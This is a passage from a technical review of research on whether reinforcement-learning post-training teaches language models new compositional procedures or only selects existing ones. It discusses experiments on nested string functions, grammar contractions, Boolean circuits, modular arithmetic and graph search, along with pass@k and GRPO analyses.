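The selection view can explain any result after the fact unless its holders commit to predictions before the fine-tuning. When a base model fails 512 times, someone can always suggest that it might succeed with 10,000 tries or a better prompt. The base model's score doesn't settle whether it already has the procedure. Mao and colleagues had two checkpoints that both scored 3.5%, and the same training with correct rewards took one to 8.5% and the other to 55% in their best runs. *Excess Description Length of Learning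 Generalizable Predictors* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate drawing out an ability from teaching one, and proposes an information-theoretic measure to distinguish them. For length, a simpler test would be to prompt the base model to use its best procedure, measure a(n) at every test length, and publish the curve before fine-tuning on short problems. If the fine-tuned model then did clearly better than the curve, the strict version of the view would be wrong for that task.

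## The view that post-training builds new procedures from parts

A model that can carry out operations f and g separately may still fail at f(g(x)). It has to identify both operations, apply g first and pass the result to f. On the construction view, reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this.

Outsiders can rarely check what a language model's pretraining data contained, so two research teams tested this view on invented tasks. Each team first taught a model the individual operations, then rewarded it only for correct final answers.

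### Nested string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that transform strings. One removes the vowels, and another puts brackets around every character. Each function had a name like func_16 that gave no hint of what it did. A Level 1 problem asks for the output of one function on a given string, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the output of the first, and so on. The model had to work out the answer by reasoning, without writing code.

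In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 Level 1 problems ten times each, with the function's code in the prompt. The team dropped the problems that the model always got right and kept the correct answers to the rest. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these roughly 116,000 examples, so that it had to memorise what each function name stood for. The fine-tuned model is the base model for what follows.

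In the second stage, the prompts never included the code. The team divided the functions into two sets, one for training and one for testing. They trained copies of the base model with reinforcement learning on Level 1 problems, Level 2 problems, or an even mix of the two. Training on Level 1 alone raised Level 1 accuracy to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on deeper problems. The table gives approximate accuracies on the held-out functions. For training that included Level 2, it shows peak values.

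| Nested functions in the problem | Trained on single functions | Training included two-function problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 25% | 70% |
| 3 | near 0% | 30% |
| 4 | near 0% | 15% |
| 5 | near 0% | 6% |
| 6 | near 0% | 2% |

Before the second type of training, accuracy was about 5% at Level 3 and 1% at Level 4. So practice on two functions improved results on three and four, which is length generalization in depth. The generalization is limited. From the third function on, each extra function cuts accuracy by at least half, though small errors compounding over the steps may explain part of the drop.

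Other studies have found similar failures after training on single skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that needed two of the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills didn't carry over to combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improved the single skills. Yuan and colleagues think single-skill training fails because it never rewards a model for combining skills.

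The researchers used Gemini-2.5-Pro to sort the answers to Level 3 problems by type of error. The base model mostly ignored the nesting and handled only one function, or misread the structure. After Level 2 training, the model never ignored the nesting. It got 28.1% of the problems right, and most of its remaining errors were within a single function.

That is a real change in how the model works, but it may not be an entirely new ability. Training on 116,000 single-function examples might have taught the model to ignore all but one function. The original Llama could presumably trace a simple nested call in ordinary code. If the first stage suppressed that ability and reinforcement learning restored it, the result is closer to selecting an existing ability than it looks. Testing the original Llama on three-function problems with the code in the prompt would help settle this.

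### Transfer to a number puzzle

The ability also carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which the model has to combine given integers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it could get 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by writing 95 + 18 − 14. A puzzle's level is the number of integers it gives, and the easiest puzzles have two.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on string problems only. Without the reinforcement learning, the model solved about 17% of three-number Countdown puzzles. It solved about 20% after string training on single functions, and 35% after string training that included two-function problems. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on two-function problems solved about 6%, and the others solved close to none. A model that had the two-function string training but no basic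 Countdown training failed completely.

It isn't obvious what transferred. In Countdown the model has to find an expression, while in the string problems it is given the expression and has to work out its value. Perhaps it learned something as general as "deal with every part of the problem before answering". It could also already combine three numbers some of the time, since its starting score was 17%. In the abstract of the version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Yuan and colleagues are careful to say that the model had never trained *with reinforcement learning* on compositional problems in the target task.

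### When pass@k hides a new skill

These results seem to contradict the finding of Yue and colleagues that base models catch up given enough tries. Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up partly because of which problems researchers choose. A new skill helps little on problems that a model can already solve in a few tries. And if a benchmark mixes many skills, improvement in one may not show because the model still lacks another.

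They tested this by comparing pass@k at each level. At Levels 1 and 2, where the base model did well with many samples, its gap to the trained model shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The gap widened on deeper problems, growing at Level 5 from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024. The model trained only on single functions stayed close to the base model at almost every level, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to produce the difference.

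A widening gap is weaker evidence of a new procedure than it seems, because training can also widen the gap by making a very rare existing procedure more common. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set with probability 0.001 per try, and training raises that to 0.04. The gap is 3.9 points with 1 try, grows to about 82 points with 50 tries, and falls to about 36 points with 1,024. The actual base model's low score at 1,024 tries is better evidence against selection, because it limits how often the model can have been using a working procedure.

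### Solutions that have to get shorter

In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object that a large pretrained model such as Llama may already have patterns for combining operations. They therefore pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch using only an invented grammar.

The grammar has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters, and no two of these strings are the same. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction does the reverse. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of these moves, each applying one rule. For post-training, the team started from a target letter, expanded it repeatedly and gave the model the resulting long word. The model had to contract the word back to the letter, writing out each step.

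The reward was 1 if the output had the right format, each step began with the word that ended the previous one, and the last word was the target letter. Otherwise it was 0. The reward didn't depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar, so an output that used an invented rule could still get a 1.

The model could write at most 256 tokens. At difficulty level 1, the shortest solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, and each later level, up to level 5, adds one more step. Training used 60% level 1 problems and 20% each of levels 2 and 3. To solve anything above level 1, the model had to find a shorter solution than the one its pretraining had prepared it for.

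Suppose the grammar lets a expand to bc, b to dff, and c to ae, and the model has to reduce dffae to a. One rule at a time, this takes three steps:

dffae → bae → bc → a.

A *macro contraction* merges steps that depend on each other. Since ae contracts to c and bc then contracts to a, the model can rewrite bae as a directly:

dffae → bae → a.

A *parallel contraction* merges steps that are independent of each other, here dff to b and ae to c:

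dffae → bc → a.

Each shortcut saves one step, and neither appeared in pretraining as a single move. Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could label every step a model wrote as a single rule, a macro contraction, a parallel contraction or an invalid rewrite.

With 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems overall and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at both levels with only 16 tries. Successful solutions at first used almost only single rules, which the model got better at applying, and the shortcuts came later. Macro contractions began to increase around training iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came after that. By the end of training, the model had already used most of its macro contractions at earlier checkpoints, so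 it wasn't finding them by chance each time.

This extrapolation differs from running a loop, such as column addition, for more turns. The token limit stays fixed as the problems get deeper, so the grammar model has to do more in each written step rather than write more steps. Its success at levels 4 and 5 is therefore good evidence that post-training built something, but little evidence about whether training on short problems can build a loop. A rule that turns "bae" into "a" is useful only in words that contain "bae". The string-function model is closer to the loop, since "apply the next function to the latest result" works for any number of functions, at least in principle.

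### What the failed answers contribute

Both teams compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model answers a set of problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains to predict the tokens of the correct ones. If post-training only had to make a model's existing good answers more frequent, rejection fine-tuning should do nearly as well as reinforcement learning.

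It did much worse than reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues repeated it over several rounds on Level 2 string problems, and accuracy at Level 3 rose by less than 1%. In the rewrite grammar, the model improved quickly at first and then stalled. It found some macro contractions, but fewer than under reinforcement learning, and it reused them less and wrote many more invalid rewrites.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a short derivation from the GRPO formula. Suppose the model gives G answers to one prompt and n of them are right. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, so each right answer scores √((G − n)/n) and each wrong one −√(n/(G − n)). Now take some feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut, that appears in k⁺ of the right answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the scores of all answers with that feature gives

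√(n(G − n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)].

The square root is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. GRPO makes a feature more likely if it is more common among right answers than among wrong answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it is less common.

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and the same invalid rewrite appears in one right answer and four wrong ones. The bracket is then 1/2 − 4/6 = −1/6, so training makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the six wrong answers, so it can't detect that the rewrite is more common among them, and it trains the model on the rewrite as part of a correct solution.

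The derivation leaves out several details of real training, including the limits GRPO places on each update. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning on the model's own current answers would push the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training with small groups of answers, four per prompt in their case, over many rounds.

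A rival explanation is that reinforcement learning explores more. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues roughly that exploration lets a model pick out reusable steps from long solutions and combine them in new ways. In the rewrite grammar, however, the model trained with rejection fine-tuning also tried many shortcuts, and it differed from the model trained with reinforcement learning mostly in how many of them were valid.

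### Shortcuts in a pretrained model

Each macro contraction in the grammar is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised a list of them. To test for something more general, Abdulsalam and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits. A circuit is a series of logic gates, each computing a true or false value from earlier ones. For example, XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so B XOR B is always false and A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. Removing one gate at a time takes two steps, while a macro reaches A in one.

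The team replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate did and how to remove a single gate. They showed the model no examples of the macros. Then they applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens. Variable names changed from problem to problem, so memorising strings wouldn't have worked.

Before GRPO, with 1,024 tries, the model solved 39 of the 40 test circuits that fit within the limit and very few of the longer ones. After GRPO, with 16 tries, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that were one gate over the limit, 20 that were two over, 6 that were three over and 4 that were four over. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro, and none relied on an invalid step.

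The macros did generalize across variable names, within limits:

| Simplification | Needed during training? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The first three work by finding a part with a constant value and removing it. The last, absorption, works differently, and the model never used it.

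The model's failure on absorption counts against the view that reinforcement learning only selected identities it already knew. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data surely included Boolean algebra, so someone who favours selection could say that once fine-tuning had taught the model which token meant XOR, reinforcement learning just brought out the textbook identities. But absorption is a standard textbook identity, so on that account it should have appeared at least as readily as X OR (Y XOR Y). The pattern looks more like a trick that the model learned during training and extended to one similar case. This is a small amount of evidence, though, with 9 and 11 test circuits for the two untrained simplifications.

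### Were the procedures really new?

In both studies, the researchers supplied the parts beforehand. A critic may feel that this concedes most of the disputed point, since the model only had to combine parts it already had. Yuan and colleagues reply that combining known operations into a strategy for previously unsolvable problems is what they mean by a new skill, and they cite psychological work that describes human skill learning in the same way. They claim only that having the parts first was enough in their experiments, not that it is necessary. Abdulsalam and colleagues say only that the base model provides ingredients and reinforcement learning assembles them, which is enough to count as construction under the definition used here.

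But besides the separate rules, the pretrained model needed some experience of carrying a reduction through several steps before reinforcement learning could compress those steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, for example, the contraction had a 1 in 4 chance of coming next in one dataset and a 4 in 7 chance in another. The higher setting also produced longer runs of consecutive contractions. Models pretrained on these longer runs used macro contractions earlier and more often, while models at the lowest setting never used them reliably. In a control, the team raised the overall share of contractions without producing the long runs, and the resulting model did about as badly as one at the lowest setting.

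That complicates the result's support for the construction view. Other groups also report stricter conditions. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught composition only when earlier fine-tuning had included examples of it. In the program-writing experiments in Ma and Anand's *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning gave models the ability to compose, and reinforcement learning maintained it without adding any depth.

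The other common objection is that no finite number of failures can rule out a rare success. Zero successes in 1,024 tries is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% on that problem. Neither team disputes this. Yuan and colleagues accept, much as Yue and colleagues do, that unlimited tries would prove nothing, and chose about 1,000 as a large but practical number. Abdulsalam and colleagues claim only that the full solutions to the hardest problems weren't "practically present" in the base model.

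Post-training can have built a new procedure from parts even if the base model's probability of producing it wasn't zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level 4 problem needs three shortcuts and the base model takes each one correctly 1% of the time. If these chances are independent, it finds the whole solution about once in a million tries, and its pass@1024 is about 0.1%. Now suppose that training on levels 2 and 3, where one or two shortcuts are enough, raises the rate for each shortcut to 60%. The chance of a complete level 4 solution rises to about 22% per try, and pass@16 to about 98%.

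Training in this example only made some steps more likely, which a defender of selection could call reweighting. But the strict selection view is about reweighting whole procedures that the base model already carries out at a noticeable rate. A model that completes a procedure once in a million tries has the steps but lacks the procedure in any useful sense. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether to count steps or whole procedures.

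### Results on less artificial problems

Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation that their string functions with meaningless names are very different from mathematics or programming, where it is often unclear what the separate skills are. The Boolean circuit experiments address this only in part, since they use a real language model but another artificial task.

*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary reasoning. It chains existing problems so that a model must solve the first to get a value it needs for the second. After reinforcement learning on chains of two, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on the original, unchained problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. The pattern resembles the step from Level 2 to Level 3 in the string task. However, the models without chained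 training already solved at least 40% of the longer chains, so they could compose to some extent. The gain could come from composing more reliably.

A longer problem can have a new structure as well as more steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two in Countdown by representing each solution as a tree in which every subtree is a smaller task. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training, as well as tree shapes they hadn't seen. The shape mattered even when the depth of the composition was the same. Models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with trees with most of the computation in the right-hand branch.

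## The view that the answer depends on what the base model can already do

On a third view, post-training selects existing procedures in some cases and builds new ones in others, depending on what the base model can already do on the task. Yue and colleagues tested base models that could solve many of the problems if they had enough tries, while Yuan and colleagues started from a model that rarely managed to nest three functions. Both teams may be right about the models they studied.

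In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu even calls the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities "ill-posed when asked in the abstract". This view could easily be made to fit any result unless someone measures the base model before training and predicts what the training will do.

### Choosing between two strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, in *Select and Improve*, taught a model two strategies for the same problems and then applied reinforcement learning. The problems used arithmetic modulo 11, where counting restarts at 0 after 10, so 8 + 3 = 0. Every prompt gave the numbers arbitrary new names, which made it harder for the model to rely on arithmetic from pretraining.

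In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and must find the result, such as what you get when you start with 2, multiply by 4, and add 3. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and must find the starting number, such as the x that gives 0 when you multiply it by 4 and add 3.

*Forward reasoning* applies the steps in order. This suits the evaluation problem, where it goes from 2 to 8 to 0. On the inversion problem, it has to carry the unknown along, from x to 4x to 4x + 3, and then solve 4x + 3 = 0. *Backward reasoning* undoes the steps, starting with the last. This suits the inversion problem, where it subtracts 3 from 0 to get 8, then divides by 4 to get 2. On the evaluation problem, it has to carry an unknown result instead.

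The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 problems of 2 to 5 steps. One version trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward solutions, and a mixed version on one or the other, chosen at random. The team then applied GRPO with an outcome reward, using problems of either 2 to 5 steps or 6 to 9 steps. The table gives each model's accuracy on new problems of 6 to 9 steps, with one try per problem.

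| Strategy in fine-tuning | Problem type | After fine-tuning | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Backward | evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Forward | evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Mixed | inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Mixed | evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
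| Mixed | both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

A model with only the unsuitable strategy did little better than guessing among eleven numbers, which is right 9.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning didn't help that model, and no model discovered the strategy missing from its fine-tuning data.

Reinforcement learning on problems of at most 5 steps raised the mixed model's accuracy on problems of 6 to 9 steps from 47.0% to 60.0%. This gain came from better selection between strategies, though it looks like length generalization. Nearly all of it was on evaluation problems, where the model had been choosing between the strategies at random. After the training, its accuracy on these problems was 91.5%, almost the same as the forward-only model's 91.7%. On inversion problems it reached 32.2%, which is within the range of the backward-only model's accuracy before and after the same training. In the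 selection view's formula, A(n) = w(n) a(n), the training raised w, the weight on the suitable strategy, and left a, the accuracy of that strategy, about the same.

Training on problems of 6 to 9 steps also improved the strategies themselves. The backward-only model's accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, although it had no other strategy to switch to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy improvement and find that it takes longer than selection, which was complete after about 40 training steps. The strict selection view can't account for the gain, but it isn't construction either, since the model could already carry out long backward solutions some of the time.

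The mixed model learned to match its strategy to the problem, whereas the models Zhao and colleagues studied settled on a single format. When evaluation problems made up 90% of the training set, the share of forward solutions rose to about 90%. So when a reasoning habit becomes much more common during reinforcement learning, the increase may just reflect which problems are in the training set.

### Why short problems didn't improve the strategy

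The backward-only model failed to improve on short problems probably because it had almost nothing left to learn from them. After fine-tuning, it solved nearly 100% of inversion problems with 2 to 5 steps. Under GRPO, a group of answers that are all right gives no more signal than a group that are all wrong. If each of G answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

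1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues sampled answers in groups of eight. If each answer has probability p = 0.5 of being correct, over 99% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. At p = 0.99 or p = 0.01, only 7.7% do. Most of the training signal on short problems would therefore have come from evaluation problems, which the backward-only model still got wrong 40% to 45% of the time. Training on evaluation problems may explain why its accuracy on longer inversion problems fell to 25.6%.

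Ordinary errors adding up also don't easily explain the drop from near-perfect accuracy at 5 steps to 38.9% at 6 to 9 steps. If the model solved 99% of problems averaging 3.5 steps, and every step were equally reliable, it would solve about 98% of problems with 7.5 steps. So the strategy seems to have worked worse at unfamiliar lengths, and an outcome reward on short problems couldn't correct this.

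Zhang, Neubig and Yue found something similar in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Their base model had 100 million parameters and was pretrained on word problems of up to 10 operations. They applied reinforcement learning to separate copies of it, each on problems from one range of depths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

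Within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Problems of 17 to 20 operations were too hard, and the reward stayed flat when the model trained on them. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved within 128 tries, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, almost none of which the base model had solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.

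The team advises training on problems that the model fails on the first try but can solve given many tries. They call this range the model's edge of competence. It moves as the model improves, so they suggest remeasuring it periodically.

The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on how well pretraining covered deep problems, meaning those near the top of the pretraining range in number of operations. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept reinforcement learning at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of deep problems in the pretraining data. When that share was 20%, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems of 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, the base model did better and reinforcement learning added less. The same post-training could therefore support the construction view with one base model and the selection view with another.

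### Two measurements to make before training

To predict which of these will happen, Qu proposes measuring two things about the base model. *Full-solution support* is how readily it produces a complete correct solution, which Qu estimates with pass@k at the largest k that is practical. *Primitive coverage* is how well the model performs each operation in a solution when the prompt supplies the current state and names the operation. If q_j is the chance of performing operation j correctly, coverage is

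c = min_j q_j.

Qu takes the minimum because one unreliable operation can block the whole solution.

When support and coverage are both high, Qu expects *amplification*, meaning that reinforcement learning should raise pass@1 a lot and pass@k at large k only a little. When coverage is high but support is low, the model is *composition-limited*. Training should raise both pass@1 and pass@k at large k if the model receives any reward; otherwise, it first needs examples of composition or easier problems. When both are low, the model is *acquisition-limited* and needs to be taught the missing operations before reinforcement learning can be expected to work. High support with low coverage suggests a faulty measurement or a model that solves the problem in another way.

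Qu also suggests giving the base model the first t steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If a few steps greatly increase its completion rate, the model may be able to perform the operations but not organise them.

The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 47215 becomes 72154. G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 72154 becomes 02154. Each test problem combined F and G in a sequence of two to four operations. Qu fine-tuned three small models on F alone or on F and G separately, and also trained some versions on 100 or 300 composed problems. All versions then went through the same GRPO training. A model earned the reward only if every intermediate string was right, which is stricter than an ordinary outcome reward. The table shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement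 learning.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, 100 compositions | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, 300 compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, 100 compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, 300 compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

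The models trained on F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries. The two Qwen models still solved none after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did improve them when their earlier training included 100 composed examples.

Where support was already high, the gains looked like amplification. With 300 composed examples, Qwen3 gained 23.7 points of pass@1 but only 10.7 points of pass@64. With 100 examples, it started much lower and gained 38.8 points of pass@1 and 30.2 points of pass@64.

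Gemma was the exception, improving greatly even though it had solved none of the test problems. Qu later checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 tries. At that rate, a test set of 150 problems would contain fewer than one solvable problem on average, so a score of zero isn't surprising. Those few successes may have been enough to start the learning. The same count for the two Qwen models would show whether they had also solved any training prompts.

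Primitive coverage was a weaker predictor. The models trained on F and 300 compositions solved at most 1% of isolated G problems, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning improved them. Under Qu's own scheme, this is a reason to doubt the measurement. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that coverage predicts anything beyond what support predicts.

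Coverage may still matter at an earlier stage. After training on the same 300 composed examples, but before reinforcement learning, Qwen3's pass@1 was 0.3% if it had first trained on F alone and 75.1% if it had first trained on both operations. Knowing both operations seems to have let the model learn to compose them from far fewer examples.

### Whether composition needs seed examples

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition, and their result seems to contradict that of Yuan and colleagues. They chained evaluation and inversion problems so that the answer to one part became a number in the next. They fine-tuned one model on ordinary problems and chains of two one-step parts, and another on ordinary problems alone. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts.

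The model with the two-part examples improved substantially on the longer chains. The other model didn't improve at all, although it could solve the separate parts. The team concluded that reinforcement learning extends composition to longer chains but doesn't teach it from scratch. They acknowledged that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much earlier exposure a model needs by varying the setting of word problems. Pretraining included problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every depth in both settings. When pretraining included no school problems, or only 0.1%, the model didn't learn to solve school problems with more than two operations. With 1%, it learned to solve them even at 20 operations.

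Shallow examples were enough to prepare a model for much deeper problems in the same setting, provided that it could solve deep problems in another setting. These examples made up 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, or about 100 million tokens, so they were less sparse than the percentage suggests. The kind of example also mattered. In a related experiment, 0.1% of pretraining data was enough when the school problems covered all depths, and the skill then transferred even when reinforcement learning included no school problems.

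A model may also need to be good at separate skills before it can benefit from training on tasks that combine them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with invented biographies. Some questions required recalling facts from training, some required reading new facts in the prompt, and the composite questions required both. For example, the prompt might name an organisation's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall that person's business partner.

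Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on composite questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar combinations of relations, such as "business partner" followed by "occupation", but only 18% on questions with a relation absent from the training questions (an appendix table gives 8%). Fine-tuning on the two skills separately gave 35% on the familiar combinations and 24% on the questions with an unseen relation. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 composite questions then nearly doubled this second model's accuracy at every level of difficulty. Models that had trained on only one of the skills generalised poorly.

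Cheng and colleagues also sampled up to 512 answers per question. The model that started with both skills kept its lead over its own base model throughout, while the model that started with composite questions lost its lead by 32 samples. They take the lasting lead as evidence that reinforcement learning created a mechanism the base model lacked. That seems too strong, because the base model already answered between 24% and 35% of the composite questions correctly on the first try, so it could sometimes combine the skills. Among questions that the model still got wrong after training, the first error did move from about a fifth of the way through the solution to nearly three quarters.

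### Using easier problems to reach harder ones

If a model never solves the target problem, training on an easier version can sometimes help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a search problem on star-shaped graphs, where several branches lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. The hard version had ten branches with ten points each.

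Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never earned a reward on the hard version. Neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor three methods meant to help when rewards are rare improved it. Two of the three methods score each intermediate step by how much it improves the chance of eventual success, which gives no information if every attempt from every point fails. When a stronger model that could solve the problem was used to estimate those chances, the trained model's answers often broke down into repeated characters or words.

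Adding an equal number of easier graphs, each with five branches of five points, to the training data worked. The resulting model solved about 85% of the hard graphs. A model trained on the easier graphs alone solved about 65% of the hard ones. This is a notable case of length generalization because the hard graphs had twice as many branches and paths twice as long, and the base model had earned no reward on them.

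But other easy graphs didn't help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored two branches of the hard graph and then guessed. When the easy graphs had five branches of two points each, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking. Both kinds of easy graph often rewarded the model for habits that fail on the hard graph. To extrapolate, a model seems to need short problems that require the same procedure as the long ones.

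This result seems to conflict with the backward-only model's failure to improve on short arithmetic. A likely explanation is that the arithmetic model had already mastered the short problems, whereas the graph model still failed on most of the easier graphs. The graph model still had to learn how to search those graphs, so practicing on them could help.

A teacher can also provide a starting point, as in Cai and colleagues' curriculum. To choose the 20 problems for the teacher in each round, they counted how many samples the model needed to get its first correct answer. Ten of the problems took more than 32 samples, and the other ten were still unsolved after 256. They chose the range of difficulties for the next stage of reinforcement learning so that enough prompts would still produce some correct answers.

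The curriculum made 226 unsolved test problems solvable, but the total number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so 38 problems that had been solvable must have become unsolved. The gains varied a lot by model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solving 90 of its 170 unsolved problems and Qwen2.5-7B solving 15 of its 50. The main comparison was with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used neither the teacher's solutions nor the sorting by difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

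Supervised training can have a similar effect on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues found that training on worked problems of 11 to 14 operations, followed by reinforcement learning on the same range, improved results on problems of 15 to 20 operations by 10.8 points over reinforcement learning alone with the same total computation. With larger computation budgets, however, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the 15-to-20-operation problems.

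### Does the frequency of complete solutions explain the differences?

Differences in how often models produced a complete solution during training may explain much of the disagreement about composition. Yuan and colleagues' base model solved some two- and three-function problems before reinforcement learning. Qu's Gemma model had a few successes and improved. The search model never succeeded on the hard graphs and learned only when it could earn some reward on easier ones. Zhang and colleagues' model improved at depths where it occasionally succeeded but stalled where it almost never did.

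The GRPO formula implies that a model doesn't learn without any reward. But a few successes can lead to much more. Zhang and colleagues' model went on to solve problems deeper than any it had trained on, and the search model trained only on small graphs solved most of the large ones. Those gains required more than repeating the solutions that earned the first rewards. This counts against the argument a defender of selection might make, that if the base model has to find a complete solution first, reinforcement learning only makes that solution more common.

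The failed composition test in *Select and Improve* is harder to explain this way. The final answer is one of eleven symbols, so a model that guesses among them has a 53% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight. The model without two-part examples was therefore probably rewarded for lucky guesses, from which it learned nothing about chaining the parts. The explanation fits this failure only if we judge what a model can already do by its sound solutions rather than its correct answers.

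Yuan and colleagues also included two-function problems in reinforcement learning, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started at three parts. A direct test would give the model that had no seed examples some two-part problems during reinforcement learning and count how often both its reasoning and its answer are sound. If it then learned to solve longer chains, it wouldn't need worked examples of composition. If it still failed despite occasional sound solutions, the two teams would have a real disagreement.

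Even a count of a model's sound solutions before reinforcement learning might not be enough to predict how much it will improve. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 10% of the composite questions and another on 20%, which gave them about the same accuracy before reinforcement learning as the model with both separate skills. All three then trained on the same questions. The model with the separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy, while the other two barely improved. All three must have been earning rewards at a similar rate at the start, so the frequency of success can't account for the difference.

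Perhaps the models trained on composite questions had memorised common sequences of relations, and the rewards strengthened those memories. The other model may have answered correctly by combining recall and reading, which would also work for new sequences. *OMEGA* provides similar evidence, since reinforcement learning on several mathematical skills together helped with combined problems only when the skills were conceptually close. If this is right, predicting what post-training will do requires knowing how the base model reaches its correct answers, which pass@k doesn't measure.

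## When models trained on short arithmetic and algorithmic problems solve longer ones

A transformer trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from its training examples. If it trains on sums of up to 30 digits and then adds 200-digit numbers, the selection view can't explain the success, because the model started with no addition procedure for training to select. Whatever works at 200 digits came from the short examples and from the help researchers built into the format or the architecture.

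A model that solves problems longer than those it was trained on may have learned a general algorithm, or something that matches the algorithm only over the tested lengths. This question is narrower than whether post-training builds new procedures, and models trained on short arithmetic and algorithmic problems let us study it separately.

### An addition by hand

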